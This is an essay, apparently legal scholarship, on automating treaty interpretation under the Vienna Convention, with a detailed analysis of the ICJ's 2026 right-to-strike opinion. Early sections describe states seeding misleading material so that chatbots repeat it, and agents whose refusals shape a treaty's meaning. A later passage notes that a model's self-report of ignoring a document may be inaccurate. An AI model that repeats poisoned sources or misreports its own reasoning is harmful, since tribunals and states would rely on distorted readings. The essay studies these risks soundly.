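If the machine is 95 per cent accurate on each party, its chance of being right about both parties to a two-party treaty is about 90 per cent, but its chance of being right about all 20 parties to a larger one is only about 36 per cent. To reach 90 per cent for all 20, it would need about 99.5 per cent accuracy on each. These figures assume that errors are independent, which in practice they would not fully be, because governments often issue joint statements and copy one another's language. The calculation still suggests that a two-party AI treaty would be much easier to start with than a global one.

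### Too much material, and false material

The most authoritative document on a treaty may make up very little of the text a language model learns from. A joint statement might appear once on a ministry's website, while thousands of articles and posts repeat an inaccurate summary of it. A model relying on its training could easily follow the summary. It might also report an objection that no state ever made. Having the model search a database of official documents would reduce both risks, but someone has to decide which documents to include.

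A government could exploit this weakness by publishing large amounts of misleading material. There is already concern that the operators of the Pravda network, a group of websites that spreads pro-Russian material in many languages, are writing more for chatbots than for people. Researchers who tested chatbots in 2025 disagreed widely about how often the chatbots repeated the network's claims, and about why. Some blamed deliberate efforts to feed chatbots the claims, while others thought chatbots used these sites mainly when reliable sources had little on the subject.

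The second explanation isn't reassuring for treaties. There may be little reliable material on a disputed clause in a new technical agreement, so a small number of planted pages could make up much of what a search returns.

Without forging anything, a state could have its officials make the same self-serving statement at every conference, knowing that a machine would read the transcripts. The law offers some protection, because a party's own statements cannot establish an agreement with anyone else. In 2016 the tribunal in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* warned that giving decisive weight to one state's later statement could raise due process concerns. Timing may also help. In a maritime dispute between Peru and Chile, the International Court of Justice gave more weight to practice close to the agreement's entry into force. An enforcer could likewise discount statements that a government made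 after the dispute began, although governments often give their views on a clause only after someone has challenged them.

### When AI agents create the practice

If states use AI agents to apply a treaty, the agents' conduct may become evidence of what the treaty means. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that international law should attribute the agents' acts to the states that deploy them. The International Law Commission borrowed its broad notion of "conduct" from the law of state responsibility, but said that the borrowing did not extend to attribution. An agent's act might therefore make a state responsible for a breach without counting as practice that expresses the state's view of the treaty. However, the Commission's remarks about private bodies with public authority suggest that some agents' conduct would count.

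Suppose both parties to the grid treaty use agents that refuse any task with at least a 20 per cent chance of breaching it. The agents give the broad reading of "attack" a weight of 0.3, so they refuse to copy grid plans. After a year, their logs contain 10,000 refusals. An enforcer that treats these refusals as practice might raise the weight of the broad reading to 0.6. The agents then adopt the enforcer's estimate and refuse even more consistently. The meaning of "attack" now appears settled, though no official in either government has considered it.

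The Commission's conclusions, properly applied, would prevent this. The agents refused because the law was uncertain, so they took no position on what it was. The two governments also had no shared understanding that they knew about and accepted, and the repetition was almost wholly unmindful. But an enforcer that saw only the agents' actions would miss all this. It would also need to know their reasons and whether a responsible official had adopted them.

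Two agents built on the same model may agree on a reading of a treaty only because of how the developer trained them. Their agreement would then be less informative than agreement between two foreign ministries that reached the same reading independently. The developer could also influence the treaty's meaning without being a party to it.

Silence also becomes harder to interpret. One state's agents might openly copy grid plans for months while its neighbour's monitoring software records every intrusion and no official reads the records. The neighbour has the information, but it would be hard to argue that it has accepted the practice. In similar cases, the Commission asks whether a government can be expected to know what its lower officials are doing. Nobody has settled whether a government should be expected to know everything in its software's logs.

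### Where a search should stop

The phrase "any relevant rules" in Article 31(3)(c) has no clear limit. Rules on cyberattacks, espionage, energy trade, self-defence or human rights might all be relevant to the grid treaty. The machine must also interpret each outside treaty, taking into account that treaty's own later practice and related treaties. If every treaty leads to five others, a search three steps deep covers 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 treaties, or fewer if some appear more than once. Some will refer back to treaties the machine has already opened, so that each depends on the other's meaning.

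Human judges rarely search too widely for relevant rules. The lawyers on each side bring the rules that help them, and the judges have limited time and know from experience which subjects are worth pursuing. A machine has fewer practical limits, and more searching may only produce more arguments. Engineers could program it to stop when further sources are unlikely to change the answer, but it would have to estimate this before reading them. Two systems with different stopping rules could then reach different verdicts, even though both had considered relevant law.

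### Closed records and limited searches

The parties could agree that the enforcer may use only documents in a shared register, each signed by an authorised official. This would exclude most forgeries and limit the volume of documents, and the parties would know what the machine had read. A party could add its practice to the register by filing a note describing how it applied a clause, and the others could have 90 days to object.

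A register would remove much of what makes practice useful. States often adjust a treaty gradually because none of them wants to state the change openly. The Security Council's members, for example, could go on abstaining without first negotiating a text about abstentions. With a register, one government could delay an adjustment by refusing to sign, and a small foreign ministry that missed a deadline could find that it had accepted a reading it disliked. If all the parties came to share a new understanding but did not file it, the enforcer would apply a meaning that none of them still held, so the parties would need a quick way to correct the register.

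A limited search would do the same for outside law. The treaty could list the other treaties the enforcer may consult, fix a date for the versions it should use, and forbid it to follow references in them to other law. This would solve the stopping problem, but the list would cover only the conflicts the negotiators foresaw. The negotiators of a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1955 might well have left out the law on the use of force, and the Court would then have had to interpret the security exception without that law.

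### How each limb scores

The rule on subsequent agreements comes closest to being one a machine can apply. A register would identify the agreements to consider, and when a joint statement is clear, separately built systems should usually agree on what it means. The Convention doesn't fix how much weight these agreements carry, because it only requires an interpreter to take them into account, but a treaty could settle this with a clause making them binding.

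Subsequent practice passes none of the four tests as the rules stand. The possible evidence is almost unlimited, and the interpreter has to judge motive, awareness and the meaning of silence. Tribunals differ over whether a practice with a few exceptions shows agreement, so separately built machines would probably differ too. Clarity, specificity and repetition affect how much weight a practice gets, but by no fixed amount. A register of practice with a set period for objections would identify the inputs, and a machine could then mostly check whether a party had objected in time instead of inferring whether it agreed.

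Other rules of international law are the hardest inputs for a machine to identify, because the search has no defined end. Lawyers can dispute whether a rule is relevant and which states must have accepted it, and separately built systems may stop searching at different points. The weight of an outside rule is just as uncertain. In Oil Platforms, an outside rule largely determined what the security exception meant, while in the dispute over genetically modified products the panel did not admit the outside treaties under Article 31(3)(c).

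## Preparatory work and texts in several languages

If applying Article 31 leaves two plausible readings and no good reason to prefer either, Article 32 allows supplementary means of interpretation, chiefly the preparatory work (the drafts, minutes and failed proposals that preceded the treaty). Article 33 covers treaties in several languages, whose versions may not match. Both articles look more like a computer program than Article 31 does, because some of their steps depend on the outcome of earlier ones.

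### The condition in Article 32

A programmer might write Article 32 as follows:

1. Work out a meaning under Article 31.
2. If that meaning is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result, let the record determine the meaning.
3. Otherwise, use the record only to confirm the meaning.

Line 2 is an ordinary conditional branch, which a computer can execute once it knows whether the condition is true. But lawyers never agreed on how much doubt makes a text ambiguous. *The Travaux of Travaux* (Mortenson, 2013), a history of how states negotiated these articles, describes the range of opinion. Hersch Lauterpacht, one of the International Law Commission's early rapporteurs on treaties, thought that any disagreement about a provision showed it to be ambiguous, while some others seemed ready to deny that ambiguity would ever arise in practice. An AI enforcer would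 mostly see clauses that the parties disagree about, so the condition would almost always be true on Lauterpacht's view and never true on the opposite view. Waldock, who drafted the rules, conceded that the clarity of a text "is in some degree subjective", a passage Gardiner quotes at the start of his account of Article 32 in *Supplementary Means of Interpretation* (2015).

Suppose a machine interpreting the invented treaty on power grids gives the narrow reading of "attack" a weight of 0.7 and the broad one 0.3. According to the record, the negotiators voted down a proposal to limit the word to destructive acts, which favours the broad reading. If the machine treats a text as ambiguous whenever the weaker reading has a weight of at least 0.25, the record may decide the case, and copying the grid plans is probably a breach. If the cut-off is 0.4, the narrow reading stands. Article 32 contains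 no cut-off. A cut-off for "manifestly absurd" would be even harder to choose, because it would have to measure how bad a result is as well as how uncertain the text is.

The program also has no instruction for cases where the record contradicts the meaning it was supposed to confirm. Gardiner regards this as the main difficulty in applying the article. Mortenson sees three ways to resolve the contradiction. It may reveal an ambiguity that the interpreter had missed, show that the parties intended a special meaning under Article 31(4), or show that the first reading is absurd given what the parties were trying to achieve. In two of these cases, the interpreter returns to line 2 and answers it differently. Whether the record may determine the meaning can therefore depend on what the record contains.

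A dispute between Qatar and Bahrain shows how much can depend on preparatory work. In 1990 their foreign ministers signed minutes, in Arabic, that allowed "the parties" to take a territorial dispute to the International Court of Justice. An earlier draft had said "either" party, but the wording was changed at Bahrain's request. Qatar then went to the Court alone. In 1995 the Court held that the text allowed this, and that the fragmentary drafting record gave no conclusive reason to think otherwise. Judge Stephen Schwebel dissented. He thought the change showed that Bahrain had refused to let one state go to the Court alone. Mortenson lists the judgment among those in which a court may have played down evidence of intent in favour of a strained "clear" meaning.

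### Did the drafters distrust the record?

On the conventional view, Article 32 makes the drafting record subordinate to the means of interpretation in Article 31. Georges Abi-Saab, a former member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, described the two articles as a "rigid sequence" of steps, each of which the interpreter must exhaust before taking the next. The drafting record comes last, and a fixed order like this would suit a programmer.

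Mortenson argues that limiting drafting history to ambiguous or absurd texts misreads what states agreed in 1969. In Mortenson's account, the delegates who rejected the American amendment objected to Myres McDougal's theory that interpreters should promote good public policy, not to drafting history. Whenever a few delegates tried to impose that limit, the others voted them down. The drafters also relied heavily on drafting history themselves when they discussed existing treaties. They knew its drawbacks, including negotiators who plant self-serving statements and states with poor access to the documents. Mortenson concludes that they expected interpreters to move back and forth between text and drafting history in any seriously contested case, rather than follow "a rigidly linear algorithm".

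Linderfalk (2014), in *AJIL Symposium*, objects that Mortenson's method assumes its conclusion, because it uses preparatory work to prove that preparatory work deserves equal standing. Linderfalk also thinks interpreters are looking for the intention of the present parties and not only that of the negotiators, because the Convention defines a party as a state for which the treaty is in force, which includes states that joined later.

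Mortenson (2014), in *AJIL Symposium*, answers the first objection by arguing that Articles 31 and 32 are themselves ambiguous about the record's status. Since everyone accepts that the record may be used to resolve an ambiguity, even a strict textualist must consult the Convention's own drafting history on this point. The answer works only if the two articles are ambiguous, and defenders of the conventional view think the separation into a "general rule" and "supplementary means" is clear enough. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether Article 32's condition for using the record is met when Article 32 is itself the text being interpreted. Mortenson accepts that later practice might have displaced the original understanding, but his opponents would have to show that the parties had agreed on the change.

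The disagreement is narrower in practice than in theory. Waldock distinguished examining preparatory work from basing a finding on it, and saw no bar to examining it even when a text is clear. As Gardiner points out, the Commission expected "frequent and quite normal recourse" to it. Arbitrators use it in this way. Arsanjani and Reisman (2010), in *Interpreting Treaties for the Benefit of Third Parties*, quote an arbitral committee that thought it "mythological to pretend" that tribunals consult preparatory work only after they find a term ambiguous. Arsanjani and Reisman dislike the excessive use of such material but do not dispute the committee's description.

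Mortenson's history is persuasive about what the drafters wanted, but it does not make the article easier to program. If he is right, the conditional branch largely disappears and the preparatory work becomes one more element to consider, with no fixed weight. Abi-Saab's account fixes the order, but the machine still has to decide whether the earlier steps have failed.

### What belongs to the record

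A machine can use preparatory work only if it can identify which documents count, and the Convention doesn't define the term. A negotiator's diary, a draft that one government sent to only some of the others, and a minister's speech to parliament may or may not qualify. *A Sliding Scale Approach to Travaux* (Shirlow and Waibel, 2021) finds that tribunals differ, and suggests that they weigh each document on a sliding scale instead of sorting documents into preparatory work and everything else. That is sensible advice for a judge, but a machine would then need weights for the documents, and those would be disputed too.

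Even a complete record may not show a common intention. Isabelle Van Damme, in *Treaty Interpretation and Preparatory Work* (Opinio Juris, 2009), is troubled by the claim that it does, especially for treaties with many parties. A delegate's speech is evidence of what one government thought, and others may have stayed silent even though they disagreed. Some records support opposing readings, like the "inconclusive" one of Convention No. 87, a labour treaty that the International Court of Justice interpreted in 2026.

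A language model could summarise thousands of pages of minutes and trace a phrase through every draft. But as with later practice, it should not assume that repetition means agreement.

### Can an interpreter ignore what it has read?

If the record may only confirm a clear meaning, an interpreter who has already read it must keep it from shaping that meaning. Research on criminal and civil trials suggests that people find this hard. Jurors and judges who hear inadmissible evidence often let it affect their verdicts.

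Shereshevsky and Noah (2017), in *Does exposure to preparatory work affect treaty interpretation?*, tested whether exposure to preparatory work changed how participants interpreted a treaty when the rules did not allow them to use it. The participants were students in international law courses and experts in the field. Exposure changed the students' interpretations, but the researchers found no such effect among the experts.

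Shereshevsky and Noah infer that experts may be better at setting aside irrelevant material, and that the ranking of the rules therefore matters in practice. If nobody could ignore the record, a rule against using it would make no difference. The result for the students is firmer than the one for the experts, since a study can miss a real effect, particularly a small one. Dunoff and Pollack (2017), in *Experimenting with International Law*, assess the study by asking whether the exposure caused the difference and whether the finding would hold outside the experiment. The second question is harder to answer for judges, who spend months with a case and hear lawyers argue from the record every day.

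A language model may not resemble the experts, because it produces its answer from all the text in front of it, and an instruction to disregard a document is just more text. A model's statement that it ignored the record is weak evidence, because the statement may not accurately describe what produced the answer. Engineers can measure the record's influence directly by running the Article 31 stage 100 times with the record and 100 times without it. If the model produces the broad reading of "attack" 60 times with the record and 30 times without it, the record has made that reading more frequent by 30 percentage points.

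The simpler remedy is to withhold the negotiating record at first. One copy of the model interprets the treaty under Article 31 and commits to an answer, including whether the text is ambiguous. A second copy then reads the record. A human court cannot separate the two steps as cleanly, because a judge cannot unread a document and the parties usually put the record in their first written arguments.

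Leaving the preparatory work out of the prompt may not keep it from the model, because the record of an older treaty, along with decades of commentary on it, is probably in the training data. A new treaty with a confidential record avoids this problem until somebody publishes or leaks the minutes. Withholding the record can also lead to legal errors. The best evidence of a special meaning under Article 31(4) is often in the drafting history, so a copy working without the record may get Article 31 itself wrong. Sealing the record would also build the conventional view into the software and exclude Mortenson's.

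Linderfalk offers a way to avoid the choice. He argues that Articles 31 and 32 govern how an interpreter justifies a reading, not how the interpreter arrives at it, so the order of consulting the materials does not matter. A machine could then read everything at once, provided that its argument from Article 31 was sound without the preparatory work. The sealed copy would no longer be a required first step, but it could still be used to check that argument. If it read the same treaty text differently, the parties would know that the preparatory work had done more than confirm the machine's reading, and they would still have to decide whether Article 32 allowed that.

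### Article 33 as a sequence

Article 33 has a clearer starting point, because a treaty normally lists its authentic texts. The interpreter first treats the texts as equal and presumes that they agree, then tries to remove any difference in meaning by applying Articles 31 and 32. If a difference remains and no text prevails, the interpreter reconciles the texts.

A treaty can provide that one language version prevails over the others, but it is uncertain when that provision applies. It might apply as soon as the wording differs, or only after the ordinary methods of interpretation have failed to reconcile the versions. The International Law Commission noticed this in 1966 and left the question to the wording of each treaty. Providing only that the English text prevails "in case of divergence" does not settle it.

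Because the texts are presumed to agree, human interpreters commonly read one version and look at the others only when somebody alleges a difference. Gazzini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Article 33.4 VCLT*, notes that the law does not strictly require them to consult every text, although doing so would be prudent.

### LaGrand and the return to purpose

Arizona sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for a killing during a bank robbery. The authorities had not told them promptly that they could contact their consulate. After Karl's execution, Germany brought a case to the International Court of Justice, which on 3 March 1999 ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep Walter alive until the judgment. Arizona executed him that day. Germany claimed that the United States had breached the order, and the United States replied that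 such orders were not binding.

The answer depended on Article 41 of the Court's Statute. *The LaGrand Case* (Frowein, 2002) sets out the English wording, under which the Court may "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken" and must notify the states of the measures "suggested". This sounds like advice, but the French text refers to measures that "doivent être prises" ("must be taken"). The two versions have equal authority, and the Statute does not provide for one to prevail.

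The Court therefore applied Article 33(4) and turned to the Statute's object and purpose. It reasoned that the Statute exists so that the Court can settle disputes by binding decisions, which it could not do properly if a party were free to destroy the disputed rights while the case was pending. The International Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *LaGrand Case* (2001), records that the Court had never before held orders for provisional measures to be binding. The Court found by thirteen votes to two that the United States had breached the order.

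The Court said that it did not need the preparatory work to determine the meaning, but still discussed it. The drafters in 1920 had preferred the French for "indicate" to the French for "order". The Court attributed this choice to its own lack of means to enforce its decisions. It concluded that the history did not rule out its reading, which is a mild form of the confirming use of preparatory work under Article 32.

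A program might have reached the same result without considering purpose, by listing the meanings that each text can bear and keeping those common to both. "Ought to" can express a duty or a recommendation, while the French verb much more naturally expresses a duty, so only the binding reading comfortably fits both. In 1924, the Permanent Court of International Justice similarly preferred the narrower meaning that harmonised with both versions of a text. The International Law Commission declined to make that preference a general rule.

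Overlap and purpose can also conflict. Suppose the grid treaty has two authentic texts, one with a word that covers only violent assaults and the other with a word for any hostile entry. Only violent assaults fall under both words, so the overlap favours the narrow reading. The preamble favours the broad one, because it gives the treaty's aim as protecting the grids from all interference. Article 33(4) requires the meaning that best reconciles the texts, with regard to the treaty's purpose, but it does not set how far an interpreter may depart from the best fit with the texts to serve that purpose. At the end of the sequence, the interpreter still has to weigh considerations that the Convention does not rank, as under Article 31(1).

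### Comparing versions by machine

Three arbitrations against Turkmenistan involved its investment treaty with Turkey, whose English and Russian versions seemed to differ on whether an investor had to sue in local courts before starting an arbitration. None of the arbitrators knew Russian, according to Crevon and Legum (2022), so they all relied on English translations that the disputing parties supplied.

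| Case | How the tribunal treated the texts | Local courts first? |
|---|---|---|
| *Kiliç* | Found the Russian text clear, as translated | Yes |
| *Muhammet Çap* | Found both texts ambiguous and turned to the treaty's purpose | No, the investor could choose |
| *İçkale* | Used a different translation and heard linguistic experts | Yes, with two partial dissents |

Crevon and Legum are not very worried about this, because one tribunal's award does not bind the next and the two states can correct a mistake between themselves. But an AI enforcer would apply its reading in every later case until the parties changed it.

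A machine that reads Russian has the advantage of not needing a translation from the parties. A translation would not have settled the matter anyway, because putting an ambiguous sentence into English means choosing one English sentence, which may remove the ambiguity. The tool should therefore compare the possible readings of each original rather than a set of English versions. Gazzini criticises the EU's Court of Justice for reasoning mainly from English in a case with 15 authentic languages, which the court sorted into two groups according to two English terms. A model trained largely on English text might do much the same without anyone noticing.

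A machine's advantage is clearer when there are many texts to compare. The trade agreement between the EU and South Korea has 273 articles in 23 equally authentic languages. Comparing every pair of versions means 23 × 22 / 2 = 253 comparisons for each article, or 69,069 in all. Gazzini proposes that AI tools interpret each text separately, flag discrepancies, group the plausible readings and try to reconcile them. People would check the results and choose between readings where necessary. He wrote in early 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, so people may now find fewer translation errors when they check, but they would still have to choose when two readings are both sound.

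Comparison on this scale also has drawbacks. If a tool wrongly flags only 1 per cent of those comparisons, it produces about 690 false alarms. There would also be many real differences, because, as the International Law Commission observed, few multilingual treaties of any length are free of them. At present most go unnoticed and do no harm. A government with a good comparison tool could search all 23 versions for the one that suited it, and parties would challenge the presumption of equal meaning in far more disputes than its drafters expected.

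### Versions that no negotiator could read

Mexico and Slovakia negotiated their 2007 investment treaty in English, and no one in either delegation spoke the other country's language. Yet the treaty has authentic texts in Spanish and Slovak. Where those texts differ from the English, the difference may reflect only a translator's choice of word.

Crevon and Legum still think Article 33 is right to treat such versions as equal. The parties to a treaty are the states, not their delegations, and the officials and legislators who approve it usually read it in their own language, as the Mexican Senate did with the Spanish text. This is a good answer to the claim that only the negotiators' language should count, but it helps less when the Spanish and Slovak texts disagree. Each legislature then approved something the other did not, and there may be no shared meaning to recover. An interpreter can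 still use the English drafts as preparatory work, since Article 32 is applied before trying to reconcile the texts.

AI translation may make such cases more common, because it lets states cheaply produce authentic versions in languages that nobody on the other side can check. It could also help negotiators find and fix differences between the versions before they sign. But if the same model translates the treaty and later compares the versions for the enforcer, it may miss its own mistranslations. A comparison by a separately built system would be better evidence that the texts match.

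### How Articles 32 and 33 score

| Provision | Inputs identified | Test decidable | Result reproducible | Weight fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 32, confirming | No. Tribunals disagree about which documents count. | Only when the record plainly supports the reading. | In part. Systems may differ over whether a mixed record supports it. | No. The article does not provide for a record that contradicts the reading. |
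| Article 32, determining | No, for the same reason. | No. Ambiguity and absurdity have no threshold. | No. A small change in the threshold can reverse the result. | In part. On the conventional view the record ranks below Article 31, which Mortenson disputes. |
| Article 33(1) to (3) | Yes, if the treaty lists its authentic texts. | Mostly. The point at which a prevailing text takes over may be unclear. | Probably, for obvious differences in wording. | Yes. The texts are equal unless one prevails. |
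| Article 33(4) | The texts are identified, but the material on purpose is less certain. | Only where a single meaning fits every text. | Not where overlap and purpose conflict. | No. The article does not fix how much the purpose counts. |

The parties could avoid Article 33(4) by making one text prevail as soon as any difference appears. At least one legislature would then approve a treaty whose decisive wording was in a foreign language.

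## The rules applied in full: the World Court's 2026 opinion on the right to strike

The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) uses nearly every element of Articles 31 and 32 to determine whether a 1948 labour treaty protects the right to strike, which its text never mentions. On 21 May 2026 the Court, often called the World Court, advised by ten votes to four that it does. Eleven of the fourteen judges added texts of their own, which show where lawyers applying the same rules to the same documents disagreed.

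### A dispute inside the labour organisation

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers have representatives. Its Convention No. 87 protects the freedom to form trade unions and employers' associations. The Convention has 158 parties, according to CEBRI's *The Right to Strike*. The Committee of Experts, one of several ILO bodies that monitor how states apply its conventions, wrote in 1959 that a ban on strikes might breach Convention No. 87. By 1992 it had concluded that Article 3 of the Convention covers strikes. The Committee on Freedom of Association, which examines complaints, reached the same conclusion.

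Employers' representatives had challenged both this reading and the experts' authority to interpret the Convention at all since 1989. In 2012 they refused to discuss any case involving strikes, and the conference committee that reviews states' compliance examined no cases that year. Bogg (2026), in *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*, notes the irony that the employers had in effect gone on strike. In November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body voted by 33 to 21, with 2 abstentions, to ask the Court for a non-binding advisory opinion. The workers' side had first proposed a second question, about the experts' authority, but the final request did not include it.

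The Court first had to confirm the text. In October 2025, just after the hearings, its Registrar pointed out that the English wording of Article 3(1) in the ILO's dossier differed from the wording in the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of treaties. The ILO's legal adviser confirmed that the dossier was correct (paragraphs 24 and 25). Much of the case depended on that sentence. A machine that had taken it from the Treaty Series, the obvious official source, would have interpreted the wrong words, whether or not the difference mattered.

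Some participants also wanted the Court to give the drafting record extra weight. Article 5 of the Vienna Convention preserves an organisation's own rules for treaties adopted within it. These participants argued that the ILO had a practice of relying on such records because they show what governments, employers and workers said to one another. The Court was not persuaded (paragraph 64) and applied Articles 31 and 32 in the usual way, as customary law, since Convention No. 87 is older than the Vienna Convention. This mattered to the employers because their best evidence was in the drafting record.

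### "Activities" and "programmes"

The Court examined the text in paragraphs 67 to 71. Article 2 gives workers and employers the right to form and join organisations. Article 3(1) gives those organisations the right to "organise their administration and activities" and to "formulate their programmes". Article 10 defines an organisation as one that exists to further and defend its members' interests. According to the Court, an activity is generally any action taken to pursue an objective. A strike is a temporary stoppage or slowdown that workers deliberately carry out to enforce or resist demands, or to express grievances. The Court therefore found strikes "capable of falling within" the ordinary meaning of "activities".

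The Court cited no dictionary for "activities". For "strike", it cited a compilation of decisions by the Committee on Freedom of Association, which had already interpreted the Convention as including the right to strike.

The Court defines "activities" so broadly that the word covers almost anything a union does, including a boycott or the occupation of a factory, so the word alone cannot show what the Convention protects. The harder question was whether Article 3 covers a union's dealings with the outside world or only how it runs itself. Most of the other items in the article, such as rules, elections and administration, are internal. Judge Peter Tomka, who dissented, thought the Convention protects the "formation, autonomy and internal administration" of organisations, but not particular forms of collective economic action, according to Global Issues' *Right to strike protected under key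 labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026). CEBRI notes that all four dissenters thought the ordinary meaning of "activities" did not compel the majority's reading.

The majority relied on Article 10, reasoning that an organisation can hardly defend its members' interests by internal administration alone. Judge Sarah Cleveland made the point more bluntly: "Workers do not form organizations to play cards" (quoted by the lawyer Julia Emtseva in *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?*, Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Vice-President Julia Sebutinde thought that Articles 3, 10 and 11, read together in good faith, were plainly broad enough to cover strikes.

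The Court also had to interpret the Convention's silence on strikes. It held in paragraph 68 that silence excludes a subject only when the text, context and purpose indicate that it is excluded. The Convention's two express limits require unions to respect national law and let each state decide how far the guarantees apply to its army and police. Neither mentions strikes, so the Court would not infer that the Convention excluded them. The majority did not have to meet Miles's stricter test of necessity for implied terms, because it found that an express word covered strikes. Sebutinde came closer to implying a term, calling the right to strike a necessary corollary of freedom of association, which would otherwise lose much of its practical effect.

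Paragraphs 72 to 74 deal with object and purpose. The Convention's preamble refers to two other ILO texts, one describing freedom of association as a means of "improving conditions of labour and of establishing peace" and the other describing it as essential to sustained progress. The Court's own statement of the purpose includes better conditions and progress but omits peace. "Peace" here probably means peace between nations, but a program that took it to mean peace in the workplace might have counted it against strikes.

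Strikes fit easily within the Convention's purpose as the Court stated it, because they are one of the main tools workers use to improve their conditions. The Court found that protecting strikes was "in line with" that purpose, which is weaker than finding that the purpose required it. Yet by the end of paragraph 74, the Court had moved from what the word "activities" can cover to what the Convention does cover.

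### No agreement, but a common understanding

The Court found in a single paragraph (75) that the parties had made no subsequent agreement about the Convention's meaning. In 2015 the government members of the ILO's Governing Body recognised that freedom of association cannot be fully realised without a right to strike, but those 28 members could not commit all the parties. A program that did not check who had agreed might have proposed their statement as a subsequent agreement.

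The Court discussed subsequent practice at greater length, in paragraphs 76 to 89. The supervisory bodies' pronouncements did not themselves count as practice, so the Court looked at how states had reacted to them. A "significant majority" of the parties had accepted the bodies' reading. Others had challenged it from time to time, and some objected during the proceedings. CEBRI names Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland. The Court held that clear opposition from "a number of" states ruled out an agreement under Article 31(3)(b).

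The Court did not specify a number. Four states are about 2.5 per cent of the parties, so a program that overlooked the earlier objections, treated silence as acceptance and required 95 per cent support would have found an agreement where the Court found none. The Court also declined to draw any conclusion from national laws and judgments, which may protect strikes for reasons unrelated to the Convention.

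In paragraphs 90 to 99, the Court applied Article 31(3)(c) and considered the two UN human rights covenants of 1966. The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights expressly protects the right to strike, as long as workers exercise it in line with national law. The covenant on civil and political rights protects freedom of association and does not mention strikes, but the committee that monitors it has treated strikes as covered for more than 25 years. Both covenants provide that nothing in the relevant article authorises parties to Convention No. 87 to prejudice that convention's guarantees.

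Eight parties to Convention No. 87 have not joined the economic covenant, and seven have not joined the civil one. Each covenant therefore binds about 95 per cent of the parties. The World Trade Organization panel's test, which required every party to be bound, would have excluded both covenants under this paragraph. The Court instead held that a rule may apply "between the parties" if it expresses their common understanding. It added that one may presume such an understanding when states have adopted the rule so widely that all the parties can be taken to have accepted it implicitly.

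The Court then examined the four parties that belong to neither covenant. The Comoros had told the Committee of Experts that it recognised the right to strike. Cuba had said that its law did not prohibit strikes. Kiribati had amended its legislation on strikes after the committee asked it to. Saint Lucia had never objected, and neither had Kuwait, which had joined the economic covenant but opted out of its strike clause.

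The Court's treatment of the objecting states seems the weakest part of the opinion. In paragraph 87, the Court found that the parties had no agreement on whether the Convention protects strikes, because some of them objected. In paragraph 96, it used the covenants to help establish the parties' common understanding that the Convention does protect strikes, although the same states were still objecting. The Court pointed out that Costa Rica and Switzerland had accepted the covenant's strike clause without reservation, and that neither Japan nor Bangladesh had rejected the right as such. But a government can accept a right to strike under one treaty and deny, without contradicting itself, that another treaty contains it.

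The dissenters made much the same objection. According to CEBRI's summary, they argued that persistent opposition ruled out any common understanding, and that the covenants were separate regimes that did not bind everyone. They also pointed out that the economic covenant lists the right to strike separately from the right to form unions, which suggests that the right to form unions does not include the right to strike. The majority can reply that Article 31(3)(b) concerns how states apply the Convention, whereas Article 31(3)(c) concerns other relevant international law, so the two paragraphs need not give the same result. That reply removes the formal contradiction, but the covenants are then mainly evidence that most parties accept a right to strike somewhere in international law.

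Vogt, in *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike under Convention No. 87*, expects this part of the opinion to help labour lawyers in countries that have not ratified the Convention.

### Was the drafting record inconclusive?

The Court found in paragraph 101 that Article 31 had left the meaning neither ambiguous nor obscure, so it could use the drafting record only to confirm that meaning. Sebutinde went further and thought the meaning was so clear that the Court didn't need Article 32. A program that measured ambiguity by disagreement would have found the meaning very ambiguous, since the ILO had argued about the point for decades.

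In paragraphs 104 to 111, the Court reviews the record. In 1947 the American Federation of Labor proposed that the ILO examine how far states protected the right to strike. The ILO's secretariat, the International Labour Office, observed that the subject related directly to freedom of association. But the UN resolution that started the drafting did not mention the right to strike. In its later questionnaire to governments, the secretariat raised the right only for public officials, asking whether the new treaty should provide that recognising their right to associate did not prejudge their right to strike.

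Most governments that replied said yes, and a few went beyond the question. The Netherlands said that the Convention should not deal with the right to strike in general, and Norway wanted the subject kept strictly separate from freedom of association. The secretariat then left out the proposed clause, explaining that several governments had emphasised, "justifiably it would appear", that the Convention related only to freedom of association and not to the right to strike. The conference would consider strikes under another agenda item, conciliation and arbitration.

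The Court concluded that the negotiators had focused on public officials and left the general question open, so the record was "inconclusive". In dissenting passages that Emtseva quotes, Tomka argued that the record "leaves little doubt" that nobody intended the Convention to include a right to strike, and accused the majority of "cherry-picking". Judge Xue Hanqin, also dissenting, thought that the Court should have focused on the text and drafting history. Global Issues quotes her description of the opinion as "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation".

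The secretariat's explanation is awkward for the majority because it refers to the right to strike without limiting the remark to officials. But it only summarized what several governments had said in reply to a narrower question. Vogt is right that it does not show that the drafters decided to exclude strikes, which is what the employers needed to prove. On balance, the record suggests that the drafters did not mean to include the right. "Inconclusive" is still a defensible, if slightly generous, description, because the record leaves uncertain whether they meant to exclude it.

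Emtseva worries that other courts now have a template for reaching a result under Article 31 and then neutralising the preparatory work by calling it inconclusive. She wonders whether the Court has "quietly licensed itself" to do this whenever the text already supports the result it wants. The worry is reasonable, because the opinion sets no standard for how one-sided a record must be before it counts as conclusive.

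She also sees an advantage in the Court's approach. The Court set out the employers' best evidence from the drafting record at some length, including the parts that weighed against its own reading, so that readers can judge it for themselves. Sebutinde would have ignored the record once the text was found to be clear. In paragraph 138, the Court also expressly left the record out of the materials that confirmed its reading.

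Engineers could test a machine for the habit that Emtseva describes. They could give several copies of the program the drafting record and a provisional answer, "protected" for some copies and "not protected" for the rest. If the copies labelled the record inconclusive only when it contradicted the provisional answer, the label would be worthless.

### Confirmation and "great weight"

The rest of the supplementary material supported the same reading. In paragraphs 112 to 115, the Court returned to the significant majority of states that had accepted the right to strike. Their practice had not established an agreement under Article 31(3)(b), but it could still confirm a reading under Article 32. Palle, in *International Labor Organization (ILO)*, calls the Court's method novel, although the International Law Commission had described this use of practice in 2018. Neither the rules nor the Court's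 opinion specifies how much support short of agreement is enough to confirm a reading.

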